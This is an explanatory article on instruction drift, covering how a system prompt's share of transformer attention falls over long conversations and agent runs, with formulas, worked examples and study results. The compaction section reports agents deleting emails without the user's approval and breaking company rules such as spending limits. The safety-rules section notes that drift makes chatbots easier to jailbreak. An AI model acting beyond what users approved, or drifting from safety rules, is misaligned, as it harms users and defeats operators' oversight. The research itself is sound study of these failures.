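# Decay of attention to system-prompt instructions over long conversations

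## System prompts, attention and instruction drift

A system prompt is text that a developer places before a conversation to tell a language model how to behave throughout it. It may set a language, a persona, an output format or a rule about what the model must never do. The model should follow it as closely in the hundredth reply as in the first, but often does not. Instruction drift is this fall in compliance over a conversation or an agent run, which is a sequence of model outputs, tool calls and tool results in pursuit of one task.

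Drift is easy to see when the instruction is about language. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests chatbots with system prompts that include "Always reply in French." Suppose a user asks a chatbot with that prompt, in English, what a tourist should do in London. The chatbot replies in French. The user goes on writing in English about trains, then restaurants, then the weather. In the eighth message, the user asks about London again, and the chatbot starts its answer in French but slips into English halfway through, even though nobody has withdrawn the instruction.

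Instruction drift is often milder in practice. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) told a small chat model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to answer only in French, then sent it eight English messages, each asking for the next chapter. The French share of its replies fell from 0.90 in the first turn to between 0.81 and 0.87 afterwards, and 78% of the 32 conversations stayed in French to the end.

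### What stays in the context

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one, and produces them one at a time. The context is all the tokens available to the model when it produces the next one. With every new message, the software around the model supplies the whole conversation again. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of developer documentation for the Claude models, describes the standard arrangement, in which the system prompt, every message and every tool result count towards the context, and earlier turns stay in it in full. It lists a maximum of up to a million tokens for current models. A system prompt of 200 tokens may be nearly the whole context at the start but, though its wording is unchanged, it makes up only 0.2% once the context has reached 100,000 tokens.

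An instruction can still disappear from the context entirely. Some chat interfaces drop the oldest text first when space runs out. Others use compaction, in which a model summarises the older messages and the software replaces them with the summary. Anthropic's *Compaction* gives a default trigger of 150,000 tokens and a default prompt for summarising the state of the task, next steps and learnings. The prompt does not mention standing rules, and summaries sometimes omit them. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an agent suggest emails for deletion after a user had told it not to act without approval. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had omitted the user's condition.

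That failure can be explained without a theory of attention, because the instruction is no longer in the context. It also seldom affects system prompts. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gave agents the same policy through different channels and then compacted the history. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the policy was a standing user instruction, by 45 when it was a memory entry and by 33 when it came from a tool. They did not rise when the policy was in the system message, which the software kept. Drift is harder to explain when the full system prompt is still present, but it is not inevitable. One model the paper tested, GLM-5.1, never broke a policy that was still visible in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens.

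### One attention head, step by step

If the system prompt's words are all still in the context, the explanation may lie in how the model uses them. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state. In LLaMA2-chat-70B, one of the models that Li and colleagues tested, each hidden state has 8,192 entries. Before the first layer, the vector encodes only the token itself. Attention moves information between tokens through units called attention heads. The term "attention" refers to the weights in an average and does not imply awareness.

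*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, describes the calculation an attention head performs for the current token, at position t. The head multiplies that token's hidden state by a learned matrix to get a query, q(t). It multiplies the hidden state of every token j in the context, from the first up to and including the current one, by a second learned matrix to get a key, k(j), and by a third to get a value, v(j). Loosely, the query encodes what kind of information would be useful at this point, the key encodes what kind a token has to offer, and the value encodes the information itself.

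The head then compares the query with each key by a dot product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results):

s(t, j) = q(t) · k(j) / √d

Here d is the number of entries in a query or key. Without the division, the dot products would tend to grow with d and make training harder. The score s(t, j) is the attention logit, and it can be any number, positive or negative. A function named softmax converts the logits into fractions:

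a(t, j) = exp(s(t, j)) / [exp(s(t, 1)) + … + exp(s(t, t))]

These fractions are the attention weights. Each is positive and together they sum to 1, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it. The output of the head is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight:

output(t) = a(t, 1) v(1) + … + a(t, t) v(t)

The prompt share, written π(t), is the sum of the attention weights from the current token to all system-prompt tokens. Li and colleagues use it as a measure of how much the prompt affects a head during generation.

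A four-token context is enough to work through this. The system prompt is "French only" and the user's message is "Hello there", with one token per word. The current token is "there". The logits below are invented, and each token's value is a single number instead of the vector a real model would use.

| Token | Source | Logit | exp(logit) | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | system prompt | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.455 | 4 |
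| only | system prompt | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.167 | 2 |
| Hello | user | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.102 | −1 |
| there | user | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.276 | 0 |

The exponentials add up to 16.24, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The prompt share is 0.455 + 0.167, or about 0.62. The head's output is 0.455 × 4 + 0.167 × 2 − 0.102 × 1 + 0.276 × 0, or about 2.05.

Suppose the conversation grows by one token, which gives the first four tokens the same logits as before and gives itself 1.5. The total rises to 20.72 and the prompt share drops to 0.49, although the logits of the two prompt tokens have not changed. Attention decay is this fall in the prompt share as the context grows. The arithmetic shows only how it can happen. Real queries change from token to token, and a head could in principle raise its logits for the prompt fast enough to hold the share steady.

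### From one head to the next token

A layer runs many heads side by side, each with matrices of its own. One head may give most of its weight to the previous word while another gives it to the opening of the text. The layer converts each head's output back to the size of the hidden state and adds it to what was there:

new hidden state = old hidden state + sum of the converted head outputs

A small network then transforms each token's hidden state separately. Li and colleagues leave this step out of their equations because it moves no information between tokens. Each later layer does the same with the updated hidden states. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks the next token.

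A model with 80 layers of 64 heads therefore has 5,120 prompt shares at every position. Any single figure for "attention to the system prompt" is either an average over heads or the value for one head.

Stacking layers gives the instruction a second, indirect path. After the first layer, the hidden state of "Hello" already contains some information from "French only", because "Hello" attended to those tokens. A second-layer head that attends to "Hello" therefore picks up some of that information, even if it gives the prompt itself no weight. This indirect path is called the relay, and π(t) does not include it.

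### Attention, effect and compliance

Discussions of drift often conflate three quantities: the attention the prompt receives, its effect on the hidden state, and the model's compliance with it. The prompt share measures only attention, so the other two need separate measurements.

To isolate the effect, Xiang runs a model twice, with different prompts followed by the same text, and subtracts one hidden state from the other at the same token and layer. The difference is the prompt offset. If the model instead generated its own text after each prompt, the two texts would differ, and the difference between the hidden states might reflect the texts alone. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) also treats attention and hidden state as separate signals, but it measures the distance between the current hidden state and that of the last prompt token, without controlling for the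 later text. A change of subject could increase that distance even if the prompt's influence had not weakened.

Researchers can measure compliance from a model's output, without access to its internals. For example, a language detector can check whether a reply is in French, and a script can check whether an agent emailed someone outside the company.

Attention can be high while the effect is small. If the value of "French" in the table above were 0 instead of 4, the prompt share would still be 0.62, because the weights don't depend on the values, but the prompt's contribution to the output would fall from about 2.2 to 0.3. Trained models contain similar tokens, called attention sinks, which receive a large weight while carrying little information. The sink is often the first token in the context, which commonly belongs to the system prompt. Xiang concludes that attention weights are a misleading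 proxy for the prompt's influence, partly because of sinks and partly because the weights don't capture the relay.

A model can also keep complying after the prompt's effect has faded. After seven replies in French, the eighth is likely to be French however little of the prompt remains in the hidden state, because the model is continuing a largely French text. Similarly, Xiang found that the language of the prompt was still recognisable in freely generated text after 512 tokens, although under a shared continuation the prompt offset for language decayed much as it did for a one-word change. Conversely, the prompt may still push the next word towards French but be outweighed by a long run of English from the user.

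A causal account of drift needs separate evidence that the system prompt's falling share of attention weakens its effect on the hidden state, and that this weaker effect changes what the model writes.

### The attention-decay hypothesis and safety rules

Li and colleagues hypothesize that attention decay causes instruction drift. In their account, the system prompt receives a smaller share of attention as the conversation grows, and so influences the replies less. They acknowledge that their observations show only that the two occur together. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) still cites attention decay as a contributing mechanism, and adds that sycophancy, a trained tendency to give people the answers they favour, may worsen the drift.

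Drifting from a safety rule is more serious than drifting from an instruction to speak French. Li and colleagues warn that a chatbot which drifts from a safety rule in its system prompt becomes easier to jailbreak, or manipulate into producing output its developer has forbidden. Training instils some refusals that need no reminder. When Chen compacted histories that contained a policy, violations rose by only 6 points for norms such as not disclosing a customer's personal data, but by 50 for company-specific rules such as a spending limit. Company-specific rules are presumably the most exposed to drift, because nothing outside the context reinforces them.

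Prohibitions seem especially likely to weaken over a long conversation. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) compares rules that forbid something with rules that require something, such as a status line in every reply. In the worst case, Mistral Large 3, compliance with the prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while compliance with the requirements stayed at 100%. An operator who checked only for the status line would have missed the decline. Each status line gives the model an example to follow in its next reply, but obeying a prohibition usually leaves no such example in the text.

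## How the prompt's share of attention is measured

The attention-decay hypothesis is based on a measured fall in the system prompt's share of attention. Measuring that share requires an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, because commercial interfaces return text without the attention weights used to generate it. For instance, Li and colleagues could test whether OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-16k followed its system prompt, but they could not measure how much attention it gave the prompt.

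The procedure has five steps:

1. Run a conversation and mark which tokens belong to the system prompt.
2. At each token the model generates, record the attention weights from that token to every token in the context, in every head of every layer.
3. In each head, add up the weights on the system-prompt tokens. The sum is π(t) for that head.
4. Choose which heads and layers to report, or average over them.
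5. Plot the result against the number of tokens or rounds.

Attention weights can be recorded after the conversation is over. The weights at each position depend only on the tokens up to that position, so one pass over the finished transcript reproduces all of them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* to study agents that answer hard questions by querying a search engine over many turns. They save the query and key vectors from a single pass over each agent run, then compute the softmax only at the positions they need, which saves a great deal of storage. LLaMA2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, has 32 layers of 32 heads, so the full set of weights for one conversation of 4,096 tokens would be about 8.6 billion numbers.

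### Choices that change the curve

LLaMA2-7B has 1,024 heads, so every conversation yields 1,024 curves, which can differ. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) maps the heads of a newer model, Qwen3-8B. Some heads give nearly 100% of their weight to the current token. In others, a long run of tokens all give heavy weight to the same earlier token. A head that attends only to the current token has a prompt share near zero from the start, so its curve can hardly fall. If a head keeps giving heavy weight to one word of the system prompt, its prompt share could stay high for thousands of tokens.

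Averaging across attention heads hides differences between them. Suppose that over a conversation the prompt's share of attention falls from 0.80 to 0.70 in one head and from 0.20 to 0.02 in another. For the same model, one could accurately report a relative loss of 12.5% (the first head), 90% (the second) or 28% (the average, which falls from 0.50 to 0.36).

The measured share also depends on which layers are included. *ThinkLess* (2025) traces attention in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which reasons at length before answering, as it solves school maths problems. Early layers spread their attention broadly over the reasoning text, while deeper layers shift it to the tokens at the text's boundaries. An average over all layers would mix the two patterns.

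Researchers must also decide which tokens count as the prompt. Including the first token, which is often an attention sink, can inflate the prompt's share. Xiang found that in Pythia-160m, a small research model, that token alone receives 5% to 10% of the attention in layers 5 to 11. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) counts only the words that state a constraint, such as a minimum length, and uses GPT-4o to pick them out. It finds that a model gives the constraint less attention while writing its answer if it has reasoned step by step first. Some of that drop may come simply from competition with the tokens that reasoning adds to the context.

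The last choice is whether to correct for the prompt's size. A 200-token system prompt might receive 30% of the attention in a 1,000-token context and 6% in a 10,000-token context. Its raw share of attention falls to a fifth, but the prompt also goes from 20% of the context to 2%. Relative to its size, its attention doubles, from 1.5 times an even share to 3 times.

*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) uses a corrected measure of this sort. It takes the tokens that carry most of a head's attention, calculates the fraction that belong to the constraint, and divides that by the constraint's fraction of the whole context. The result is averaged over all the heads in the last four layers. Across seven models, failed answers to maths tasks scored higher on this measure than successful ones at most steps. The raw share better indicates how much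 of a head's output can come from the prompt, while the corrected measure shows whether prompt tokens get more attention than other tokens. Attention decay, as Li and colleagues describe it, is a fall in the raw share, which can happen even while the corrected measure rises.

### The first curves

Li and colleagues published the first measurement of π(t) over whole conversations in their 2024 study of drift. They had two copies of a model talk to each other, each with its own system prompt, and tracked one copy's attention to its own prompt. They ran 12 conversations with LLaMA2-7B, whose context holds at most 4,096 tokens, and plotted the attention of a single head, the eleventh in layer 24. The plot covers only the tokens that the tracked copy wrote, with gaps where the other copy was speaking.

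The prompt share falls in steps. It stays roughly constant while the chatbot writes each reply, and is sharply lower when the chatbot starts its next one, after a message from its partner.

If an attention head gave every token the same weight, a 100-token prompt would have half the attention at 200 tokens, a quarter at 400 and a tenth at 1,000. Its share would fall with every new token, whoever wrote it. The measured share instead falls in steps, and the number of turns seems to matter more than the number of tokens. Li and colleagues conclude that the decay is specific to conversation. On their account, the prompt's share should stay level when a model only continues a text, because the model is in effect writing one long turn.

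One head out of 1,024 is weak evidence for that conclusion, and the paper gives no reason for choosing it. A researcher who looks through many heads for a clear pattern will usually find one. The plot doesn't show how common the staircase is in the other heads.

Li and colleagues also compared LLaMA2-7B with LLaMA2-7B-chat, which Meta made from it by further training on human feedback. The chat version gives the system prompt a larger share of its attention, but that share still declines from round to round. They take this as a sign that such training reduces drift but cannot eliminate it. Because they compared only attention, the result supports a narrower conclusion, that chat training can raise the prompt's share. It also suggests that curves from a model without chat training may understate the share in the chatbots people use.

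The study tested compliance mainly on LLaMA2-chat-70B, in 200 conversations, but measured attention on the 7B models. Head 11 of layer 24 in the smaller model has no counterpart in the larger one. No conversation has both an attention curve and a compliance curve, so the study cannot show whether the chatbot stopped following its prompt in the same rounds in which attention dropped most.

### A steadier fall in Qwen2.5

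Xiang measured the prompt's share of attention using Wikipedia text instead of a conversation. In each test, the model read a prompt of roughly 30 tokens followed by a long Wikipedia passage. In the first layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, attention to the prompt fell on average in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. The pattern held up to 2,048 tokens, the longest distance tested.

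Under an exact 1/t law, the share halves whenever t doubles. Its graph is a straight line with a slope of −1 on logarithmic axes. Xiang gives the measured slope for each doubling, and the last column below converts it into the fraction of the share that remained after that doubling.

| Tokens since the prompt | Slope | Share left after the doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 64 to 128 | −0.94 | 52% |
| 128 to 256 | −0.42 | 75% |
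| 256 to 512 | −1.25 | 42% |
| 512 to 1,024 | −1.38 | 38% |
| 1,024 to 2,048 | −0.64 | 64% |

The prompt's share of attention fell unevenly, swinging about 30% above and below the 1/t line. Xiang attributes these swings to the way the model encodes position. Over all five doublings, the share fell about 25-fold, to about 4% of its starting value, whereas an exact 1/t law would give a 32-fold drop.

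Xiang also multiplies the prompt's share of attention by the total number of tokens. This product stays constant if the share halves each time the context doubles, and it equals the prompt's length if every token gets equal attention. In the first layer, the product stayed between 6 and 11, so a prompt of about 30 tokens received between a fifth and two fifths of an even share. At 2,048 tokens, that was no more than about 0.5% of the attention. In the second layer, the product rose from 12 at 128 tokens to 17 at 2,048, so on average the share fell by slightly less than half with each doubling.

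### Staircase or slope

According to Li and colleagues, the prompt's share of attention should stay level while a model reads or writes one continuous text, but Xiang's curve falls steadily over such a text. The two studies differ in so many ways that their results may not conflict.

Scale might explain some of the flat stretches, but it cannot explain the staircase pattern. Suppose the share follows 1/t and the chatbot writes a 150-token reply when 2,000 tokens already separate it from the prompt. The share falls by only 7% during the reply, which would look flat on most plots. But a message of the same length from the partner should then also reduce the share by only about 7%, and Li and colleagues saw sharp drops there. In the first rounds, a reply that takes t from 300 to 450 should cut the share by a third, which would be hard to mistake for a plateau.

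The layer may matter more. In the first layer, a token's query and key encode only the token itself and its position, so a head there cannot detect a change of speaker or subject. By layer 24, the hidden states contain a good deal of information about the conversation, so a head could respond to a new turn, for example by shifting its attention to the message that the chatbot has to answer. The prompt's share of attention could well decline smoothly in the first layer and in steps in layer 24 of the same model.

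Li and colleagues argue that a model's own words resemble what is already in the context, while a partner's words add new material that draws attention away from the prompt. Xiang's Wikipedia passages came from other people and were unrelated to the prompts, so if they are right, the prompt's share of attention should fall throughout.

Other results count against that explanation. In a preliminary run, Xiang let the model write the continuation itself, and the prompt offset decayed at nearly the same rate as with human text. The offset does not measure attention, but such a similar decay would be surprising if the prompt's share stayed level. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) tracks a model's attention to an image it has to reason about. The image's influence peaks within the first few tens of generated tokens and then declines, although the model is writing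 every word. An image is not a system prompt, but it also enters the context once, at the start. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the chatbot's partner was a copy of the same model, so its messages differed from the chatbot's replies only in the system prompt behind them and the markers that showed whose turn it was.

The models also differ in family and, by a factor of 14, in size. A simple experiment could separate these explanations by recording every attention head of one chat model over a set of conversations, then recording the same heads again with the model's replies replaced by human text of the same length.

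### Attention by region in tool-using agents

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's context into six regions: system instructions, stored memories about the user, the description of the tool, the user's request, the part of the tool call already written, and the formatting tokens that mark where messages begin and end. Because attention weights sum to 1, any share that one region loses goes to the others. Measuring each region shows where it goes, which a curve of the prompt's share alone cannot show.

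They use it to study an error in which a memory unrelated to the task changes an important tool setting. For example, an agent remembers from earlier chats that the user likes to skim novels. When the user asks it to merge a large product catalogue, the agent therefore sets the tool's validation mode to "quick", although the job calls for "comprehensive".

One study measures attention at the point where Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct would make the error. The researchers write out the model's tool call up to the setting in question, so that the next token decides the outcome. They record the attention weights at that one position and average them over all heads in layers 40 to 79 and over 105 scenarios. Averages over a whole reply are less informative because most tokens have little to do with whether the model obeys. For example, a chatbot that must answer in French largely determines whether it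 obeys in its first word or two, so its attention in the middle of a sentence may be irrelevant.

Each scenario has two versions, one with memories that reveal a relevant bias, such as impatience, and one with neutral memories of the same format, length and level of detail. With the biased memories, the model gave more attention to the memory region and the formatting tokens, and less to the tool description, the request and the unfinished call. In layer 75, the extra attention went mostly to memories that shared words with the setting or its wrong value. Replacing those words with synonyms reduced the excess error rate from 0.33 to 0.24, so shared wording explains only part of the effect.

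This experiment varies what the memories say while keeping the context length about the same. Every scenario is a single turn, so the experiment provides no evidence of attention decay, but it shows that attention can move between regions without a change in length. Across the eight models that Dabas and colleagues tested, neutral memories degraded 5% to 12% of the critical settings, and biased memories degraded 38% to 83%. If an agent breaks a rule late in a run, the cause may be something it has just read rather than its distance from the system prompt.

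The study also shows that the measured share depends on which text is counted as the prompt. In its main setting, the system prompt includes the memories. Counting the whole system prompt as one block would therefore record the shift in attention towards the memories as a gain for the prompt, just as the agent was getting its task wrong. The share of attention on the rules alone is a more useful measure for questions about rules.

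### Long agent runs

Searches of the literature from 2025 and 2026 found no measurement of the system prompt's share of attention turn by turn through a long agent run in a current model. *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking* (2026) provides related evidence from dialogue. It averages attention over layers and finds that the attention to any single past turn falls as the conversation gets longer.

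Zhang and colleagues made the closest measurement for agents, analysing 150 search runs for each of three open-weight models from 2026: Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. At the first token of each new reasoning step, they added up the attention to the agent's earlier reasoning and to its earlier observations (the search results and web pages its tools returned). Reasoning received 53.7% and observations 25.6%.

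They do not report the system prompt's share separately, but the remaining 21% or so of attention is split among the system prompt, the user's question, all past tool calls and the current step. On average, then, the system prompt received at most about a fifth of the attention in these runs, and probably much less.

Token counts also predict attention poorly. By the end of a run, observations make up more than 85% of the content but get only a quarter of the attention. The latest observation gets about 10%, the one before it 1.7%, and older ones around 0.7% each. If a system prompt competes for attention mainly with the agent's own reasoning, thousands of tokens of old web pages may reduce its share less than their number suggests.

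The agents gave little attention to reasoning from the middle of a run, but the share rose again to about 4% for the oldest turns, so attention does not simply fade with distance. Zhang and colleagues interpret this rise as the agents returning to their original plan. The system prompt comes just before that plan, so its share might recover in a similar way. Their curves don't show whether it does, because they pool runs of different lengths by relative position rather than following one piece of text as the context grows.

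All three models have newer architectures in which only every fourth layer uses the softmax attention described earlier (8 of 32 layers in the two smaller models and 10 of 40 in the largest). The other layers use linear attention, which condenses the earlier text into a running state of fixed size and produces no softmax weights. Those layers have no prompt share to record, so even a complete measurement would cover only a quarter of the layers through which the system prompt can affect the output.

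## Why the share falls as the context grows

Because the attention weights in a head sum to 1, a system prompt of fixed length should lose share as the conversation grows, even if the head still gives its tokens as much weight relative to other tokens as before. This effect, called dilution, is the simplest explanation for attention decay. Li and colleagues instead propose a geometric explanation, in which how far the share falls depends on who writes the new tokens.

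### The dilution formula

Suppose the context holds P system-prompt tokens and n later ones. Every later token has the same logit, s, and every prompt token has a logit that is higher by d. (This d is a logit advantage and has nothing to do with the d under the square root in the attention formula.) The exponentials of the prompt tokens add up to P·e^(s+d), and those of the later tokens to n·e^s. The factor e^s cancels, which leaves

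π = P·e^d / (P·e^d + n)

Each prompt token therefore counts as much as e^d later ones. For a prompt of 500 tokens, the formula gives these shares:

| Logit advantage d | One prompt token counts as | Share at n = 500 | Share at n = 9,500 | Share at n = 99,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 later token | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
| ln 10 ≈ 2.3 | 10 later tokens | 91% | 34% | 5% |
| ln 100 ≈ 4.6 | 100 later tokens | 99% | 84% | 33% |

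A larger advantage delays the fall but does not prevent it. The share reaches one half when n equals P·e^d, and well beyond that point it halves with each doubling of n.

Real logits differ from token to token. The formula still holds exactly if e^d stands for the average exponential of the prompt tokens divided by the average exponential of the later ones. It can also be rearranged:

ln(π / (1 − π)) = d + ln P − ln n

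The last term is dilution. P is fixed, so any other change in the share has to come from a change in d. To keep the share steady while the later text doubles in length, a head would have to raise d by ln 2, or about 0.69, and softmax doesn't do this automatically.

An untrained model shows almost pure dilution because its random weights spread attention almost evenly. In the first layer, the prompt can affect a later token only if that token attends to it directly. Xiang measured how this effect faded in an untrained Pythia-160m and fitted the curve P / (P + n), with P as a free parameter. The best-fitting P was about 30 for prompts that averaged 26 to 32 tokens and about 17 for a set of shorter prompts, so prompt length was enough to predict the curve.

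### A guarantee that arrives too late

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if the logits stay within fixed limits, the weight of every item must eventually shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of items. The paper also reports an experiment with a small model trained on sets of at most 16 items. When the model ran on larger sets, the weights of its attention head spread out towards an even split.

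Xiang's dilution lemma puts a number on this for prompts. If every logit in a head lies between −B and B, then

π ≤ P·e^(2B) / (P + n)

If every attention score lies between −B and B, the prompt's share is largest when every prompt token scores B and every other token scores −B. Each prompt token then gets e^(2B) times the weight of any other token. Scores are bounded this way in most current transformers because the models rescale each hidden state to a standard length just before attention. The learned matrices can stretch a vector of that length only so far, which limits every dot product. The limit depends on the model's weights and applies to any text of any length.

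However, the bound is very high. Xiang shows that 2B can be replaced by the gap between the largest and smallest logits that a token actually produces, and measures that gap in Pythia-160m. Before training, the median gap is about 2. After training, it is 17 to 18 in the first three layers, so e raised to the gap is more than 10 million. For a 30-token prompt, the bound drops below 1 only after about 700 million tokens, while Pythia's context holds 2,048. Since a share can never exceed 1 anyway, the bound is uninformative at any length that anyone could test. In the deep layers the gap is at least 69, the point at which the smallest weights become too small for the computer's number format.

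The lemma therefore guarantees that the share eventually falls, but not that it falls within a real conversation. The roughly 1/t decline in the first layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B is a finding about that model, where d happened to stay between about −1.6 and −1.0. Xiang likewise treats the decay rates of trained models as measurements, not as predictions of the theorem.

### The cone account

Li and colleagues start from the observation that the internal vectors of neural networks tend to point in similar directions and so occupy a narrow cone. They work with convex cones, which are sets of vectors that contain every weighted sum of their members, as long as the weights are positive.

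Their Theorem 5.1 mainly assumes that the vectors of the system-prompt tokens lie in or very near a cone of few dimensions, and that every attention head maps vectors in that region to vectors in the same region. Under these assumptions, every token that a simplified model then generates also lies in or near the cone. This is because a head's output is a sum of values with positive weights, so it stays in the cone, and so does the hidden state after that output is added. The same argument then applies to the next layer and the next token.

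The theorem's limit on how far generated tokens can be from the cone does not grow with the length of the text. For example, if up to 10% of a prompt vector's length may point outside the cone's dimensions, and the cone spreads 60 degrees to each side of its axis, the limit for generated tokens is about 20%, however many tokens the model writes.

Li and colleagues use this to explain why the prompt's share stays level within a reply. They say the chatbot's own tokens point the same way as the prompt's, while a user's tokens may point elsewhere, which widens the cone and lowers the share. Proposition A.1 covers an extreme case, in which user tokens point in random directions. The cone then almost certainly fills the whole space once there are slightly more than four times as many user tokens as entries in a hidden state.

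For LLaMA2-chat-70B, whose hidden states have 8,192 entries, the result that the cone fills the space requires about 33,000 user tokens, eight times what the model's context can hold. A cone can fill a space only if it is built from more vectors than the space has dimensions, so this can never happen within a 4,096-token context. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that real messages are not random, and they add a second result for milder cases, which compares the volume of the original cone with that of the widened one. Up to a constant, this ratio shrinks by a fixed factor with each dimension that the user's text adds. If that factor is 0.1, ten new dimensions reduce the ratio ten-billion-fold, far more than the measured decline in attention.

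The assumptions behind the theorem are also hard to accept. A cone built from the prompt has at most as many dimensions as the prompt has tokens. "Always reply in French" has about five, so the theorem would keep every word of a reply about London close to a five-dimensional subspace of an 8,192-dimensional space. The simplified model also feeds its last hidden state straight back in as the next token, whereas a real model picks a token from its vocabulary. It leaves out layer normalisation and the small nonlinear network (the MLP) that follows attention in each layer, although that network can push a vector out of the cone. So can any of the 70B model's 5,120 attention heads that cancels a feature by adding its negative.

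The most serious gap is in the step from the cone to the prompt share. The theorem describes where token vectors lie but does not cover queries, keys or softmax. If the chatbot's tokens were as similar to the prompt as the theorem implies, a head might well give each of them about as much weight as a prompt token. The share would then fall as P / (P + n) through dilution, rather than level off. Li and colleagues call their model idealised and note that it ignores how tokens are distributed within the cone.

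### Where the two accounts disagree

Dilution with a constant d predicts a smooth curve, no matter who writes the text. The cone account predicts that the share stays level while the chatbot writes and drops when someone else does. The one head that Li and colleagues plotted follows the cone account's pattern, while Xiang's first-layer average roughly follows the smooth curve.

The rearranged formula allows both effects to occur in the same head. Suppose the share stays at 40% during a reply while the later text grows from 300 to 450 tokens. Dilution alone would have lowered the share to about 31%, so d must have risen by ln 1.5, or 0.41. If the share then drops to 25% within the first few tokens of the next reply, and the user's message is too short to explain this, most of the drop comes from a fall in d. A staircase is therefore compatible with dilution, but a second cause must raise d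 during replies and lower it between them.

The cone might be that cause, but a simpler possibility is that each new message contains tokens with high logits of their own. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could compute d at every generated token and check whether it drops more after a message on a new subject than after one that repeats the prompt's words. If the cone is the cause, the difference should be large.

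### Attention sinks

According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token, the usual attention sink, often receives the largest weight in 98% of the heads of LLaMA and other widely used models. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) measures the average weight on that token. A typical value is about 0.5, which in a context of 160 tokens is about 80 times what the token would receive if attention were spread evenly.

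Sinks exist partly because softmax forces every head to distribute a full unit of weight, even when no token in the context is useful to it. A token with a very high logit and little content can absorb the surplus harmlessly. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) traces the effect in Llama-2-7B, the model whose attention Li and colleagues plotted. The first token receives little weight in the earliest layers, but around layer 2 both its weight and the norm of its hidden state jump. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) finds further sinks among the chat-formatting tokens of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

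A sink changes both the size of the prompt's share and how fast it falls. If the first token of the same 500-token prompt has a logit 10 above the rest, and all other tokens tie, it counts as about 22,000 ordinary tokens. With the sink included, the prompt's share falls from 70% at n = 9,500 to 18% at n = 99,500. The share of the other 499 tokens, which contain the actual instructions, falls about fourfold, from 1.6% to 0.4%, compared with tenfold when there is no sink. The instructions start with much less attention but lose it more slowly, because the sink already holds most of the weight at n = 9,500 and its weight doesn't grow with the context.

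Attention sinks probably don't start the decline. Xiang followed Pythia-160m through training and found that the prompt's effect on later hidden states began to fade faster between steps 128 and 512. At step 1,000, the first token's average attention weight was still at or below 0.003.

In some newer models, a head can give little attention to every token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes adding a learned term to each head's softmax denominator, so that the weights on real tokens can sum to less than 1, or even to nearly 0. A low prompt share in such a model may mean that the head is giving little weight to any token, so the prompt's share of the total weight on real tokens is also worth reporting.

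### Position encoding

Most of the models discussed so far use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Some pairs rotate faster than others. The attention logit for a query and a key depends on the difference between their angles, and therefore on the distance between the two tokens. Each pair's contribution to the logit rises and falls like a cosine as that distance grows.

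The prompt's advantage d can therefore change as a conversation gets longer, even if the query and key are otherwise the same. Rotation does not lengthen a vector, so RoPE cannot raise a logit above Xiang's ceiling and can change the share only within the bound. The swings of about 30% around the 1/t line in Qwen2.5-0.5B correspond to changes in d of only about 0.3. Xiang suspects that the contributions of different pairs cancel at some distances, but has not matched the swings to the model's rotation speeds.

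An alternative called ALiBi reduces each logit by a penalty proportional to distance. At a penalty of 0.01 per token, a prompt 1,000 tokens back loses 10 from its logits, which divides its weight relative to the current token by about 22,000. The share then falls exponentially, much faster than through dilution alone. Xiang's lemma does not apply because ALiBi's logits have no lower limit.

### Scaling the logits with length

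If dilution subtracts ln n, the obvious remedy is to make the logits grow with ln n. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplies every logit by s·ln N before the softmax, where N is the number of tokens in the context and s is a number that each head learns. A prompt token then counts as N^(s·d) later tokens instead of e^d:

π = P·N^(s·d) / (P·N^(s·d) + n)

If s·d is above 1, the prompt's share rises towards 100% as the context grows. If it is below 1, the share still falls, but more slowly than before as long as d is positive.

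For models that switch to the new function after training, Nakanishi starts s at 0.168. With that value and d = ln 10, the 500-token prompt gets 65% of the attention at n = 9,500 and 30% at n = 99,500, compared with 34% and 5% under ordinary softmax. Scaling amplifies a head's existing preference, so it can help a system prompt only in heads that already favour the prompt. It has no effect when d = 0, and it makes the decline steeper when d is negative, as in the first layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B.

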